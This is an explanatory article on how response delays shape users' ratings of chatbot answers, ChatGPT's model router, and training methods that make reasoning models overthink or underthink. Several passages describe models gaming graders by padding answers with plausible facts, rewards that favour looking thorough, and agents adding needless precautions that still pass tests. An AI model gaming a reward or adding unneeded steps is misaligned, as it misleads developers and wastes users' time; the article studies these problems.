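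### The same model after 2, 9 or 20 seconds

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested how waiting alone changes people's opinion of an answer. The 240 participants were US adults who used AI assistants at least once a month. Each did three writing tasks with help from GPT-4o, which was then the default model in the free version of ChatGPT. About half had creation tasks, such as inventing a slogan or filling in the missing middle of an article. The rest had advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who wants to become a full-time artist.

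The researchers randomly assigned each person to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of every answer. The server held the text back until the time was up, so the longer waits involved no extra work by the model. Participants saw only a pulsing cursor while they waited, and the text then appeared at the same speed for everyone. The same model wrote all the answers, but the texts weren't identical because it responded live to each person's own prompts.

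Afterwards, participants rated the answers on seven qualities, from 1 to 7. Waiting time made a detectable difference to two of them.

| Wait before each answer | Thoughtfulness | Usefulness | Noticed a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5.76 | 6.19 | 26.6% |
| 9 seconds | 6.09 | 6.44 | 66.3% |
| 20 seconds | 6.11 | about 6.4 | 81.5% |

People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful than people who waited 9 or 20 seconds did. For usefulness, only the difference between 2 and 9 seconds was statistically significant, although Tan and colleagues write in their abstract that both longer waits did better. They also describe usefulness as highest at 9 seconds. The 20-second figure in the table is calculated from their other averages, and it is too close to the 9-second figure to give much support for a peak.

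Waiting time had small effects on ratings. After allowing for the type of task, it accounted for 3.7% of the variation in thoughtfulness ratings and 3.2% in usefulness ratings (measured by partial eta squared). The 2-second group differed from the others by about 0.3 standard deviations. The type of task mattered much more for usefulness, accounting for 13% of the variation, with higher ratings for creation tasks.

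The result for thoughtfulness is also firmer than the one for usefulness. Testing seven qualities makes it more likely that at least one will show an apparent effect by chance. A strict correction for this multiplies each p-value by seven, where the p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance alone. The p-value for thoughtfulness rises from 0.007 to 0.049, just under the usual limit of 0.05. The p-value for usefulness rises from 0.028 to 0.196, well above the limit.

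The researchers dropped 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended, which may have made the groups less comparable. This rule allowed 0.4 seconds of extra delay in the 2-second group but 4 seconds in the 20-second group, so it may have removed people with slow connections mainly from the 2-second group.

### What people did while they waited

Whether participants waited 2 seconds or 20 had no detectable effect on how many prompts they sent or how often they copied and pasted. They also reported similar levels of effort and frustration. The kind of task did affect the number of prompts, which averaged 6.2 for the three creation tasks and 5.1 for the three advice tasks.

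Of the 140 people who had noticed a delay, about 45% wrote that it made little or no difference to them, and 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Another 14% found the wait acceptable as long as the answer was good.

About 14% of participants suspected that a technical problem had caused the delay, most often after the longest waits and in the advice tasks. One person in the 20-second group wondered whether their internet connection had failed. Only 7% called the delays frustrating or disruptive. Twelve people changed how they worked, for example by packing more into each prompt, and seven of them were in the 20-second group.

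### The labour illusion

Long before chat assistants existed, psychologists found that waiting can raise ratings. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) ran five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites. People sometimes preferred a slower site to one that gave the same results instantly, if the slower site showed signs of effort.

The blog post *Do we prefer websites that take longer to load?* (2011) quotes the researchers' summary of two of their experiments. In one, people searched for a flight and saw either a progress bar or each airline as the site checked it. The version that showed the airlines got higher ratings, even when people waited up to a minute. In the other, each person booked the same trip on two sites that gave identical results. One site responded at once without showing any work, and the other took 30 or 60 seconds and showed what it was doing.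 Most people preferred the slower site.

Buell and Norton attribute this partly to reciprocity, because people value a service more when they feel someone has made an effort for them. Tan and colleagues point to the effort heuristic, a mental shortcut of judging quality by how much work seems to have gone into something. They also describe an earlier study of image generators, whose users often thought a longer wait meant the AI was "thinking harder" and sometimes rated identical images higher as a result.

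In the travel experiments, the slow site displayed the work it was doing, while participants in the chat experiment saw only a cursor. Many assistants now show a summary of their reasoning while the user waits, which is closer to the travel site. Those summaries may improve people's opinion of an answer more than a silent delay would, though none of the experiments tested this.

Showing work can also improve it. *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency* describes food service experiments in which customers and staff could see each other. Customers reported 22.2% higher quality, but the staff also felt more appreciated and service times fell by 19.2%, so part of the improvement was real. In the chat experiment, the delay began only after the model had received its prompt, so it couldn't have improved that answer.

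### Why ratings are a poor guide to effort

A developer might test whether more reasoning helps by comparing a quick version of an assistant with a slower one that reasons more. If users rate the slower version higher, the extra reasoning may have improved the answers, but the ratings could also mislead the developer, because the wait may have made the answers seem better.

| | Delivered after 2 seconds | Delivered after 9 seconds |
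|---|---|---|
| Answer written with little reasoning | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Answer written with more reasoning | 5.8 | 6.1 |

The developer compares the top left with the bottom right and finds a gain of 0.3. But users would have been just as pleased with the less-reasoned answer if the assistant had delayed it by seven seconds. To separate the two effects, the developer has to vary reasoning and waiting independently. This is easy for a fixed set of questions because the model can write its slower answers in advance.

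The error can also go the other way. If a long wait annoys people, they may rate a better answer lower than it deserves, and the developer will conclude that the reasoning was useless.

Developers who train a model on such ratings risk rewarding it for looking thorough. Length can mislead raters in a similar way. Ratings also can't reflect mistakes the user hasn't found. For example, a user may be happy with a lease summary until the landlord enforces a clause it left out.

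Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of writing and research tools might slow some replies on purpose. They acknowledge that this can be deceptive, since users can't check how long the model worked and may trust a slow answer too much. They want companies to disclose deliberate pacing or let users control it. A better argument for some delays is that they give people time to think. Tan and colleagues cite studies in which well-designed delays made people less likely to accept wrong advice from an AI, a benefit that requires no extra reasoning from the assistant.

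### How ChatGPT's router chose

ChatGPT provides evidence from ordinary use, on a far larger scale but in far less detail. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router based this choice on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the need for tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on data from real use, including when people switched models, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct.

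Each of these signals can mislead a router. People switch models only if they know there are several. Preferences can reflect how much work an answer seems to have taken. Correctness is the most reliable of the three, but nobody can measure it for a condolence letter. OpenAI's list of what the router considered also omits how much harm a mistake would do, except to the extent that the type of conversation indicates it.

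Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that many users resented losing control over which model they got, and some suspected OpenAI of deceiving them. OpenAI brought back an older model, GPT-4o, for paying users and said it had fixed faults in the routing. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routers, told Goldman that routing is an intuitive idea but that getting it to work is "very nontrivial". Users also had other complaints about GPT-5, including the loss of models they had grown attached to, so the backlash was only partly about effort being set automatically.

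The router got many more people to use reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites figures that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published soon after the launch. Reasoning use rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

The Decoder points out that most users don't know that different models exist, and that many who do can't tell which suits their question. The low starting figures therefore don't show that hardly anyone needed reasoning. The higher figures reflect the router's choices, so they don't show how many people needed it either. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare the two models' answers to the same requests.

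### Why OpenAI removed the router for free users

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped switching models automatically for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. After that, they got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected reasoning from a menu. Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching.

OpenAI gave two reasons for the change. Its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) state the aim as "to maximize choice". This explanation is weak, since free users could already select reasoning by hand and the change only removed the automatic option. OpenAI also told WIRED that, according to user feedback, free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back for them once the technology had improved.

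The Decoder, drawing on WIRED's reporting, attributes the claim that the router reduced daily use to an unnamed source familiar with the matter, not to OpenAI. According to this source, fewer people used ChatGPT each day because reasoning models can take minutes to answer a complex question. The Decoder doesn't report how large the drop was or how OpenAI measured it.

OpenAI may also have wanted to save money, because reasoning models cost more to run and free users pay nothing. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presents the change as a saving for OpenAI, but OpenAI did not confirm that interpretation. These explanations could all be true at once. A company has good reason to drop a feature that costs more and drives people away, even if it gives better answers.

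### Automatic selection since then

OpenAI has continued to shorten waits and to hand the choice back to users. These are the main changes in its release notes.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Paying users can set the thinking time, and the default for Plus becomes shorter |
| January and February 2026 | OpenAI shortens the default thinking time twice more |
| June 2026 | A simpler menu offers Instant, Medium and High, and users decide whether Instant may switch to Medium |
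| August 2026 | Free and Go users get a "Think" button for harder questions |
| September 2026 | Automatic switching from Instant to reasoning ends for Plus and Pro |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 can start to answer while it is still thinking |

OpenAI explained the January change by writing that "we observed users prefer faster responses". This is evidence from real use, but OpenAI didn't publish how strong the preference was or how it measured this. OpenAI also accidentally shortened the Extended setting and restored it 25 days later. During that time, people who had asked for more thinking got less than OpenAI intended and had no simple way to check.

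Even before September 2026, users couldn't always tell when the system had switched. OpenAI explained in its guide to GPT-5.5 that ChatGPT always showed a reasoning trace to people who had selected Thinking themselves, but might not show one if Instant had passed the request on and the reasoning was brief.

OpenAI has ended automatic switching between models for most users, though ChatGPT can still switch models for safety reasons. The model a user selects may also still adjust its reasoning to the request, as OpenAI said GPT-5.1 Instant did on tougher questions. At the end of October 2026, customers on the Business plan could still let Instant use additional thinking automatically, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

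With the October change, more effort doesn't have to mean a longer wait for a first answer. If the assistant answers at once and adds to the answer later, an impatient user can leave with the first part, and others can wait for more. This suits a question about holiday destinations better than a yes-or-no question about a drug dose, where the user might act on the first part before the model corrects it.

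### Slower answers that please people and drive them away

People in the experiment thought slightly better of slower answers, while ChatGPT users preferred faster ones, according to OpenAI and the unnamed source. These findings are compatible because the two groups were waiting for different things and had different options.

The longest wait in the experiment was 20 seconds, but reasoning models can take minutes. Even 20 seconds made some participants suspect a fault. Participants averaged 5.7 prompts each, so those in the 20-second group waited only about 100 seconds longer in total than those in the 2-second group, in a session that typically lasted 25 minutes.

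Participants also had a reason to stay, because they were paid $4 for completing three assigned tasks. ChatGPT's users bring their own questions and can give up or try a search engine instead. Tan and colleagues note that their participants faced no deadlines or other real consequences of delay, and may have been more patient than people at work.

Each participant experienced only one speed, so nobody could compare a slow answer with a fast one. With the router, the same person could get an instant reply to one message and wait a minute for the next. Tan and colleagues review earlier research suggesting that an unexpected delay can undermine confidence in a system. They also cite a study of web search in which people were more likely to click on the page that loaded faster, even when the content was the same.

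In the experiment, the same model wrote every answer, so the ratings isolate the effect of waiting. ChatGPT's router changed the model as well as the wait, so the answers differed too. If the router did reduce daily use, the delay may have put people off, they may have disliked the reasoning model's style, or its answers may have been no better for everyday questions. The source blamed the delay, but daily totals aren't enough to separate these causes.

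Finally, ratings and return visits measure different things. A person can sincerely rate an answer as thoughtful and still decide that the next question isn't worth another minute. The company that decided on the rollback also had to pay for the computation, so its decision is weaker evidence of what users want than a published experiment in ChatGPT would be.

### What each reaction can show

A satisfaction rating doesn't show how bad an answer would have to be before a user rejected it. Average usefulness ratings of 6.19 and 6.44 out of 7 suggest that most people in both groups got something they could use, but the difference between the averages doesn't show where that threshold lies. Asking people whether they would use the result unchanged, as ParanoiaEval did, is more informative.

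Ratings also leave out the people who gave up. Suppose 100 people use a fast version of an assistant, and all of them stay and rate it 6.0 on average. Another 100 use a slow version. Fifteen leave before the answer arrives, and the other 85 rate it 6.4 on average. The slow version looks better, but if the 15 who left had each rated it 1, its average would be 5.6.

An edit is more specific than a rating because it shows which change the user thought worth making. Correcting a wrong date suggests that the result was not good enough, while changing "Hi" to "Hello" may only reflect taste. A lack of edits shows less, partly because the user may have thrown the result away. In the waiting experiment, about 90% of participants copied some of the assistant's text at least once, but only 46% pasted anything.

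A follow-up prompt can mean that the first answer failed or that it was good enough to build on. Participants sent more prompts in the creation tasks than in the advice tasks, but they rated the answers in the creation tasks as more useful. Treating every follow-up as a complaint would therefore have wrongly suggested that the answers in the creation tasks were less useful. Asking the model to regenerate an answer is a clearer sign of dissatisfaction, but only 6.7% of participants did so.

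When a user leaves before the answer arrives, it reflects their patience more than the answer's quality. They didn't expect the answer to be worth the rest of the wait, but they may have been wrong, because people rarely know how long a wait will be. Leaving after the answer arrives is even less informative, since satisfied and disappointed users alike may close the window.

ChatGPT's "Answer now" button, which The Decoder describes, could provide better evidence. It stops the reasoning and gives an immediate answer, so users can accept less work without leaving. Less reasoning was probably enough for those who then use the answer as it is, but probably not for those who ask the model to think again. This evidence would leave out people who would have been happy with less reasoning but waited anyway, and users who press the button may accept a wrong answer without noticing.

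Switching to a higher thinking level after a quick answer is a sign that the assistant put in too little effort. But only users who know about the setting and can see that the answer is weak will switch. Before the router, fewer than 1% of free users' requests or sessions may have involved such a choice, so a company that relied on this signal would have learned mostly from a small and unusually knowledgeable group.

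Daily use is the least direct measure of the threshold. It can fall because answers are slow or because one complete answer makes follow-up questions unnecessary, and it can rise because people enjoy the conversation, whether or not the answers are good.

A company could learn more by randomly varying how much its assistant reasons about similar requests while keeping the wait the same. It could then record which users used the result unchanged, which corrected it and which later reported a mistake. These records wouldn't show errors that users missed, so the company could also have a sample of the accepted answers checked independently.

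## How training teaches models to do too much or too little

Training teaches a model how much effort to put in by reinforcing whatever behavior earns a reward. The model can learn to do too much if the reward doesn't depend on length, or to stop too soon if the reward penalizes length too heavily.

### Rewards that ignore length

The training method that Raschka describes rewards only correct final answers and ignores the reasoning trace, so a correct answer after 200 tokens earns the same reward as one after 20,000. DeepSeek tried to use the trace when it trained DeepSeek-R1, but found that this didn't help.

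*AdaCtrl* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why reasoning traces grow when the training reward ignores length. One more check raises the average reward if it corrects even one answer in a thousand, and the extra tokens aren't penalized. Without that gain in accuracy, ignoring length wouldn't make traces longer.

Results from Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, fit this explanation. They trained small Qwen3 models on 40,000 mathematics problems with a reward for correctness alone. The 8B model's average response grew from 1,009 to 3,546 tokens, while its accuracy rose from 51.3% to 65.5%. Much of the extra reasoning was therefore probably useful. But the 4B model averaged 803 tokens on simple word problems, while a version trained with a length penalty averaged 104 and was just as accurate.

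The training algorithm itself can also bias a model towards long wrong answers. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard GRPO divides each answer's influence by its length. If a wrong answer has a total weight of −1, each token gets −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer but only −0.0001 in a 10,000-token one. Training therefore discourages each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. For correct answers, the same division favours short ones, so the push towards length comes from questions the model gets wrong. A variant called DR-GRPO removes the division. The bias may help to explain why wrong answers tend to be long, although hard questions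 would also produce that pattern.

### Judges and tests that favour extra work

Developers can't write a program to check whether a condolence letter is good, so for open-ended requests like this, they often ask people or other models to choose between two answers. They then train a reward model to predict those choices, and train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

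A slight preference for length can enter at the first step. Suppose judges choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the reward model will score the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher. A real improvement that wins 60% of comparisons at equal length would raise the score by the same amount. The assistant can then raise its score by adding text instead of improving the answer.

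Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model with an automated grader that compared each response with a checklist of what a good answer should contain. The company reports that models can exploit such graders by adding many plausible facts, some of which may match items on the list. It therefore added another grader, which checks claims by searching the web and penalises those that fail. This discourages padding with false claims, but it doesn't penalise true facts that the user doesn't need. A length-neutral reward would also have to remove the advantage of length itself, for example by comparing only answers of similar length.

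The evidence about human judges is less direct and mixed. People in the waiting experiment found delayed answers slightly more thoughtful, but the developers in ParanoiaEval gave lower ratings to runs with unnecessary precautions. Human ratings could plausibly have made assistants wordy, but these studies don't establish that. Judges usually see the reply but not the hidden reasoning trace, so their preferences explain long replies better than long reasoning.

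Tests of agents have a similar gap. In ParanoiaEval, most runs with an unnecessary precaution still passed the task's tests. A reward based only on such tests would be the same for a run with a needless backup as for one without it. It would also encourage any extra check that might catch an error. This may be why agents check so much, but that is still conjecture. Testing it would require training the same agent with and without a penalty for needless steps.

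### Whether effort rises with difficulty

The example traces that models learn from may be another cause. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, argue that these traces vary widely in length and rarely follow any rule about how much reasoning a problem deserves. They define a question's complexity, κ, as the smallest number of basic steps in any valid solution, and propose that an ideal model's reasoning tokens, *C*, should be roughly proportional to it:

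C(x) ≈ α · κ(x).

Computing κ is usually impractical, so Zhang and colleagues test two consequences of the rule. A more complex question should get at least as many tokens as a simpler one, and two unrelated questions asked together should get about as many as the two get in total when asked separately.

To test the first consequence, they wrote 40 questions in mathematics, science, language and code, each in 30 versions that repeat an operation more and more times. Effort nearly always rose with the number of repetitions. For nine of the ten models, the overall rank correlation between effort and repetitions was between 0.97 and 1.00. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with 0.88 overall and −0.35 on the language questions, where it tended to reason less as the work increased. But this test is easy to pass, because a model that writes out every repetition will write more when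 there are more of them.

All ten models did badly on the second test, which used 250 pairs of mathematics problems. For each pair, Zhang and colleagues compared the tokens a model used on the combined question with the total it used on the two problems separately. They then added up the differences and divided by the sum of those totals. If two problems take 1,000 and 2,000 tokens separately but 2,000 together, the deviation is 33%. The models' deviations ranged from 32% to 53%. Chance accounts for some of this, since the researchers sampled only eight responses per question and a model's traces vary in length. The measure also doesn't show whether the combined questions got too much reasoning or too little.

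In the paper's opening example, DeepSeek-R1 used about 300 more tokens to square a number than to add numbers and then square the result, and it was less accurate on the simpler question. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* takes its headline from this case, but the paper's main results show the opposite for most models.

Zhang and colleagues then trained four small models on about 3,900 correct traces, chosen so that the trace lengths for each pair of questions added up as closely as possible to the trace length for the two questions combined. The 1.5B model's deviation fell from 53% to 31%. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by 3.2 to 5.0 percentage points across the four models, compared with 1.7 to 3.0 points when the researchers picked correct traces at random. This is good evidence that the choice of examples affects both effort and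 accuracy, but it doesn't prove that badly matched examples caused the original problem. The selection rule may also have favoured short traces, whose lengths usually differ by fewer tokens, which could explain some of the improvement.

### A fixed price for every token

The simplest remedy for overthinking is to charge for length:

reward = correctness − λ × length,

where correctness is 1 or 0, length is the number of tokens and λ is the price of a token. This example uses λ = 0.0001 and invented accuracies.

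| Question | Tokens | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 | 95% | 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93 |
| Easy | 2,000 | 95% | 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 30% | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Hard | 10,000 | 80% | 0.80 − 1.00 = −0.20 |

The token penalty teaches the model to drop 1,800 unneeded tokens on the easy question. The same penalty teaches it to give up early on the hard question, because the 9,000 extra tokens incur a penalty of 0.90 and add only 0.50 in accuracy.

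Lowering the per-token penalty λ helps in this case. The longer attempt raises accuracy by 0.5 and uses 9,000 more tokens, so it gets a higher reward than the shorter one whenever λ is below about 0.000056. But if the extra tokens raised accuracy only from 0.3 to 0.6, λ would have to be below about 0.000033. A penalty low enough for every hard question would do little to keep answers to easy questions short.

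Developers can also exempt some tokens from the penalty. *Allspark* (2026) describes training in which the penalty is zero up to 5,000 reasoning tokens, then rises by 0.15 for each further 5,000 up to a maximum of 0.30. If a correct answer scores 1 before the penalty, the long attempt at the hard question would now score 0.65 and the short one 0.30, so the model would keep working. But on the easy question, neither 200 nor 2,000 tokens would be penalized, so the penalty would not reduce the excess there.

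Lee and colleagues tried a bonus for short correct answers. The shortest correct answer in a group earned 0.2 extra, one twice as long earned 0.1, and wrong answers earned nothing. Compared with standard GRPO, accuracy fell from 61.8% to 58.5% on AIME 2024 but rose from 53.3% to 56.6% on MinervaMath, another set of difficult problems. The average over four benchmarks hardly changed.

### CODA and the price of easy questions

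CODA lets the price depend on how hard a question is for the model being trained. Wu and colleagues assume that the gain in accuracy from more tokens shrinks quickly on easy questions and more slowly on hard ones. Training then works as follows:

1. The model answers each question 16 times, and *s* is the share of correct answers.
2. If *s* is above 0.75, the question counts as easy, with weight E = (s − 0.75)/0.25. If *s* is below 0.25, it counts as hard, with weight D = (0.25 − s)/0.25. Otherwise both weights are zero.
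3. Each answer gets a relative length, ℓ, between 0 and 1, which is higher for the longer answers in the group.
4. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns 1 + (0.2D − 0.2E) · ℓ.

If 15 of the 16 answers are correct, E = 0.75, so a long correct answer (ℓ = 0.8) earns 0.88 and a short one (ℓ = 0.2) earns 0.97. If only two are correct, D = 0.5, so the long correct answer earns 1.08 and the short one earns 1.02. A correct answer always earns at least 0.8, so the model can't gain by giving a short wrong answer instead.

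The table compares CODA with two other ways of training the 4B model. Each cell gives accuracy and the average number of tokens.

| Benchmark | Correctness alone | Length penalty that ignores difficulty | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 92.5%, 803 | 92.5%, 245 | 92.8%, 104 |
| GSM8K | 90.9%, 722 | 91.3%, 405 | 90.5%, 168 |
| AIME 2024 | 25.8%, 9,618 | 22.1%, 6,715 | 25.4%, 8,863 |
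| AIME 2025 | 19.6%, 9,391 | 17.5%, 6,298 | 20.8%, 8,650 |
| Average of eight benchmarks | 62.7%, 4,128 | 62.0%, 2,717 | 63.2%, 3,276 |

CODA removed most of the tokens on easy problems and kept most of them on hard ones. The simpler penalty saved more tokens overall but lowered accuracy on AIME by two to four points, which is only about one problem in each year's set of 30. An 8B model trained with CODA used 16% fewer tokens than one trained for correctness alone, with almost the same accuracy (65.6% against 65.5%).

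Wu and colleagues say CODA encourages deeper reasoning on hard problems. But on AIME, the 4B model trained with CODA used 8% fewer tokens than the one trained for correctness alone, so CODA preserved long reasoning there rather than lengthening it. Wu and colleagues also found that rewarding length in wrong answers made the model write more without becoming more accurate.

### Credit for parts of a trace

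A penalty on total length doesn't distinguish useful corrections from pointless ones. DASH, a method Lee and colleagues published in July 2026, uses segment-level credit assignment, which evaluates the parts of a trace separately. Standard GRPO gives every token in a trace the same credit, so if the model finds the correct answer and then abandons it, even the reasoning that found the answer counts as a failure.

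DASH looks for places where the model commits itself, with words such as "the answer is", and compares each of these answers with the correct one. Suppose the correct answer is 205. A trace first gives 245, changes it to 205 after some more work, and finally settles on 185. DASH treats its three parts differently:

- The reasoning before 245 gets slight encouragement, because the trace went on to find the correct answer.
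- The reasoning from 245 to 205 gets full encouragement, because it corrected a mistake.
- The reasoning from 205 to 185 gets discouragement, which grows up to threefold as it continues.

Each time the model reconfirms a correct answer, it gets less credit than the time before. A trace that reaches the correct answer and then abandons it gets partial credit overall, and gets more if the model spent less of the trace going wrong.

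Lee and colleagues trained Nemotron-4B, a small reasoning model from NVIDIA, and tested it on four sets of difficult mathematics problems.

| Training algorithm | Average accuracy alone | With DASH |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 56.95% | 57.48% |
| DR-GRPO | 58.13% | 59.45% |

About half of the 2.5-point gain in the abstract, from 56.95% to 59.45%, comes from replacing GRPO with DR-GRPO. DASH itself added 0.5 and 1.3 points, and it lowered DR-GRPO's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 50.3% to 47.5%. The gains over GRPO were larger with two other models, at 1.5 and 4.1 points.

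DASH changes how a model reconsiders more than how much it writes. Its correct traces contained about twice as many resolved contradictions as GRPO's, and Lee and colleagues describe the reasoning as longer but more productive. Repeated confirmation of a correct answer still earns some reward, so the method does less to reduce redundant reasoning. It also requires the correct answer, which limits it to questions with answers that a program can check.

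### Letting the model and the user decide

AdaCtrl trains a model to judge a question's difficulty before answering, while letting the user overrule that judgement. It has two stages:

1. The model learns from 8,000 examples. Half are easy problems with short solutions and the label "Easy", and half are hard problems with long traces by DeepSeek-R1 and the label "Hard".
2. In reinforcement learning, the model answers each question 16 times and begins each answer with a label. A question counts as easy if more than 62.5% of the answers are correct.

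In the second stage, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. A correct label adds 0.5. If the model chose "Easy", a brief answer can add up to 0.5 more, but if it chose "Hard", length doesn't affect the reward. A user can also insert either label to force a short or a long answer.

The table shows results for a 14B model. The second stage rewarded both comparison models only for correctness. One had learned only from long traces, and the other from AdaCtrl's mixture of short and long examples.

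| Benchmark | Long examples, correctness reward | Mixed examples, correctness reward | AdaCtrl |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 24.2%, 18,549 tokens | 27.5%, 17,722 | 34.6%, 15,173 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3%, 18,294 | 24.2%, 17,088 | 25.8%, 14,477 |
| MATH500 | 70.6%, 6,398 | 75.6%, 4,657 | 79.2%, 3,210 |
| GSM8K | 91.1%, 2,815 | 94.0%, 378 | 94.1%, 316 |

On GSM8K, nearly all of the token savings came from the examples, not the new rewards. Like the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, this suggests that the traces a model imitates strongly affect how much it later writes. The rewards made more difference on the harder benchmarks, where they saved tokens and improved accuracy.

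The model's labels became more sensible during reinforcement learning. At first, it labelled most problems as easy, even on AIME. By the end, the 7B version labelled about 98% of AIME problems as hard and more than 99% of GSM8K problems as easy. The labels also controlled length far better than asking for a shorter answer did. When the researchers asked another model to stay within 500 tokens, its answers became only 5% to 12% shorter.

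A success rate is still an imperfect measure of difficulty, because a model may solve a problem 80% of the time only by reasoning for 10,000 tokens. AdaCtrl would count that problem as easy and reward a shorter answer. CODA would also apply its easy-question penalty, but at that success rate the penalty could remove at most 4% of the reward.

### How developers train effort settings

An effort setting needs a signal that the model can read and training that links the signal to an amount of work. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the signal is a line such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation. The programmer Armin Ronacher points out that this line works only because the model was trained to respond to it. *ThinkDial* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes an open recipe for building similar settings.

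Alibaba's Qwen3 has a simpler control. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) describes the model's thinking mode as either on or off. Users can choose whether the model reasons before answering, but not how much.

Thinking Machines says it trained a finer control for Inkling by changing the effort level in the system message and the penalty per token together during reinforcement learning. The earlier accuracies and two example penalties are enough to show why this works.

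| Effort level and price per token | Easy question: 200 or 2,000 tokens | Hard question: 1,000 or 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort, λ = 0.0001 | 0.93 or 0.75 | 0.20 or −0.20 |
| High effort, λ = 0.00002 | 0.95 or 0.91 | 0.28 or 0.60 |

The model learns to stop early on the hard question when the message sets effort to low and to continue when it sets effort to high. On the easy question, the short answer scores higher at both levels. A user who chooses an effort level is in effect choosing how much each token counts against an answer. Inkling accepts any value from 0 up to but not including 1, with a default of 0.9. Its traces also became terser during training, which Thinking Machines attributes entirely to the pressure for efficiency.

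*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three modes, Non-think, Think High and Think Max. DeepSeek gave each mode its own length penalty and text limit during reinforcement learning. Think Max also adds an instruction to the system prompt, which begins, as Ronacher quotes it, "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted." DeepSeek trained specialist models separately, then combined their skills in a final model through on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes its own answers and learns from how the specialists would have continued them. A later model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, takes a number from 1 to 100 in its system prompt, according to the prompt format in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026).

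*Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI also used several effort levels in reinforcement learning for its model. Diogenes's outside notes on that report, also titled *Kimi K3*, describe nine specialists, one for each combination of subject area and effort level, which Moonshot merged by on-policy distillation. Kimi's *Use reasoning effort* lists the settings as low, high and max. The default is max, so a developer who leaves the setting out gets the most effort.

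Each company chooses its own length penalties, limits and training examples, so effort levels with the same name are hard to compare across companies. *E1* proposes training a model to follow a relative level of effort instead of a number of tokens, because users would need to know how hard a problem is before choosing a number.

### Why a higher setting can do worse

If training worked perfectly, a lower token price could never reduce average accuracy. Let A₁ and L₁ be the average accuracy and length of the best behaviour at a high price λ₁, and A₂ and L₂ the same for a lower price λ₂. Each behaviour must score at least as well as the other at its own price:

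A₁ − λ₁L₁ ≥ A₂ − λ₁L₂

A₂ − λ₂L₂ ≥ A₁ − λ₂L₁

Adding the two lines gives (λ₁ − λ₂)(L₂ − L₁) ≥ 0, so the behaviour with the smaller λ is at least as long. It is also at least as accurate, by the second line.

This result covers only averages over the training tasks, and it assumes that training found the best possible behaviour for each penalty on effort. A user has one task and usually runs it once. The task may be unlike any in training, and the run may go badly by chance. Thinking Machines' *Thinking effort* warns that higher values don't guarantee longer responses or greater accuracy on every sample.

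AdaCtrl shows that average accuracy can fall when a model gives longer answers. On MATH500, its 14B model scored 79.2% when it chose its own difficulty labels and 74.4% when the researchers forced the "Hard" label, which made its answers 66% longer. On GSM8K, forcing the label made answers about eight times as long and slightly less accurate.

A higher effort setting can also change what an agent does. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that, at higher effort, agents can devote a smaller share of their reasoning to drawing conclusions from information they already have and a larger share to retrieving more, verifying it and recovering from problems. Whether this helps depends on the task. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), high effort raised the scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points but lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. On 28 tasks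 that required initiative, Kimi passed 52% of runs at its default setting and 27% at high effort. At high effort it wrote 26% more tokens but made fewer tool calls per run (54, down from 89), so it seems to have thought more and investigated less.

Time limits create another problem, because a penalty per token doesn't reflect how quickly a situation changes. *LOLPlay* (2026) tested models on 36 tasks in the real-time video game League of Legends. GPT-6 Astra completed nine tasks at low effort, nine at medium and six at high. It took more than twice as long to respond at high effort as at low. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed two, one and none. The numbers are small, but none of the three models compared at different effort settings completed more tasks at a higher one.

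Higher effort brings clear gains elsewhere. In the study of abductive reasoning (finding the best explanation for some evidence), gpt-oss-20B's accuracy on the hardest third of the questions rose from 53.8% at low effort to 69.2% at high, but it showed no clear gain on the easiest third. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), agents tried to improve machine-learning algorithms. The share of submissions that changed how the algorithm learns rose from 8% at the lowest effort to 64% at the highest, and the average score roughly doubled. At low effort, agents mostly adjusted budgets and other minor settings. Penalizing extra work could therefore discourage the ambitious attempts these tasks need.

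### Stakes and thresholds

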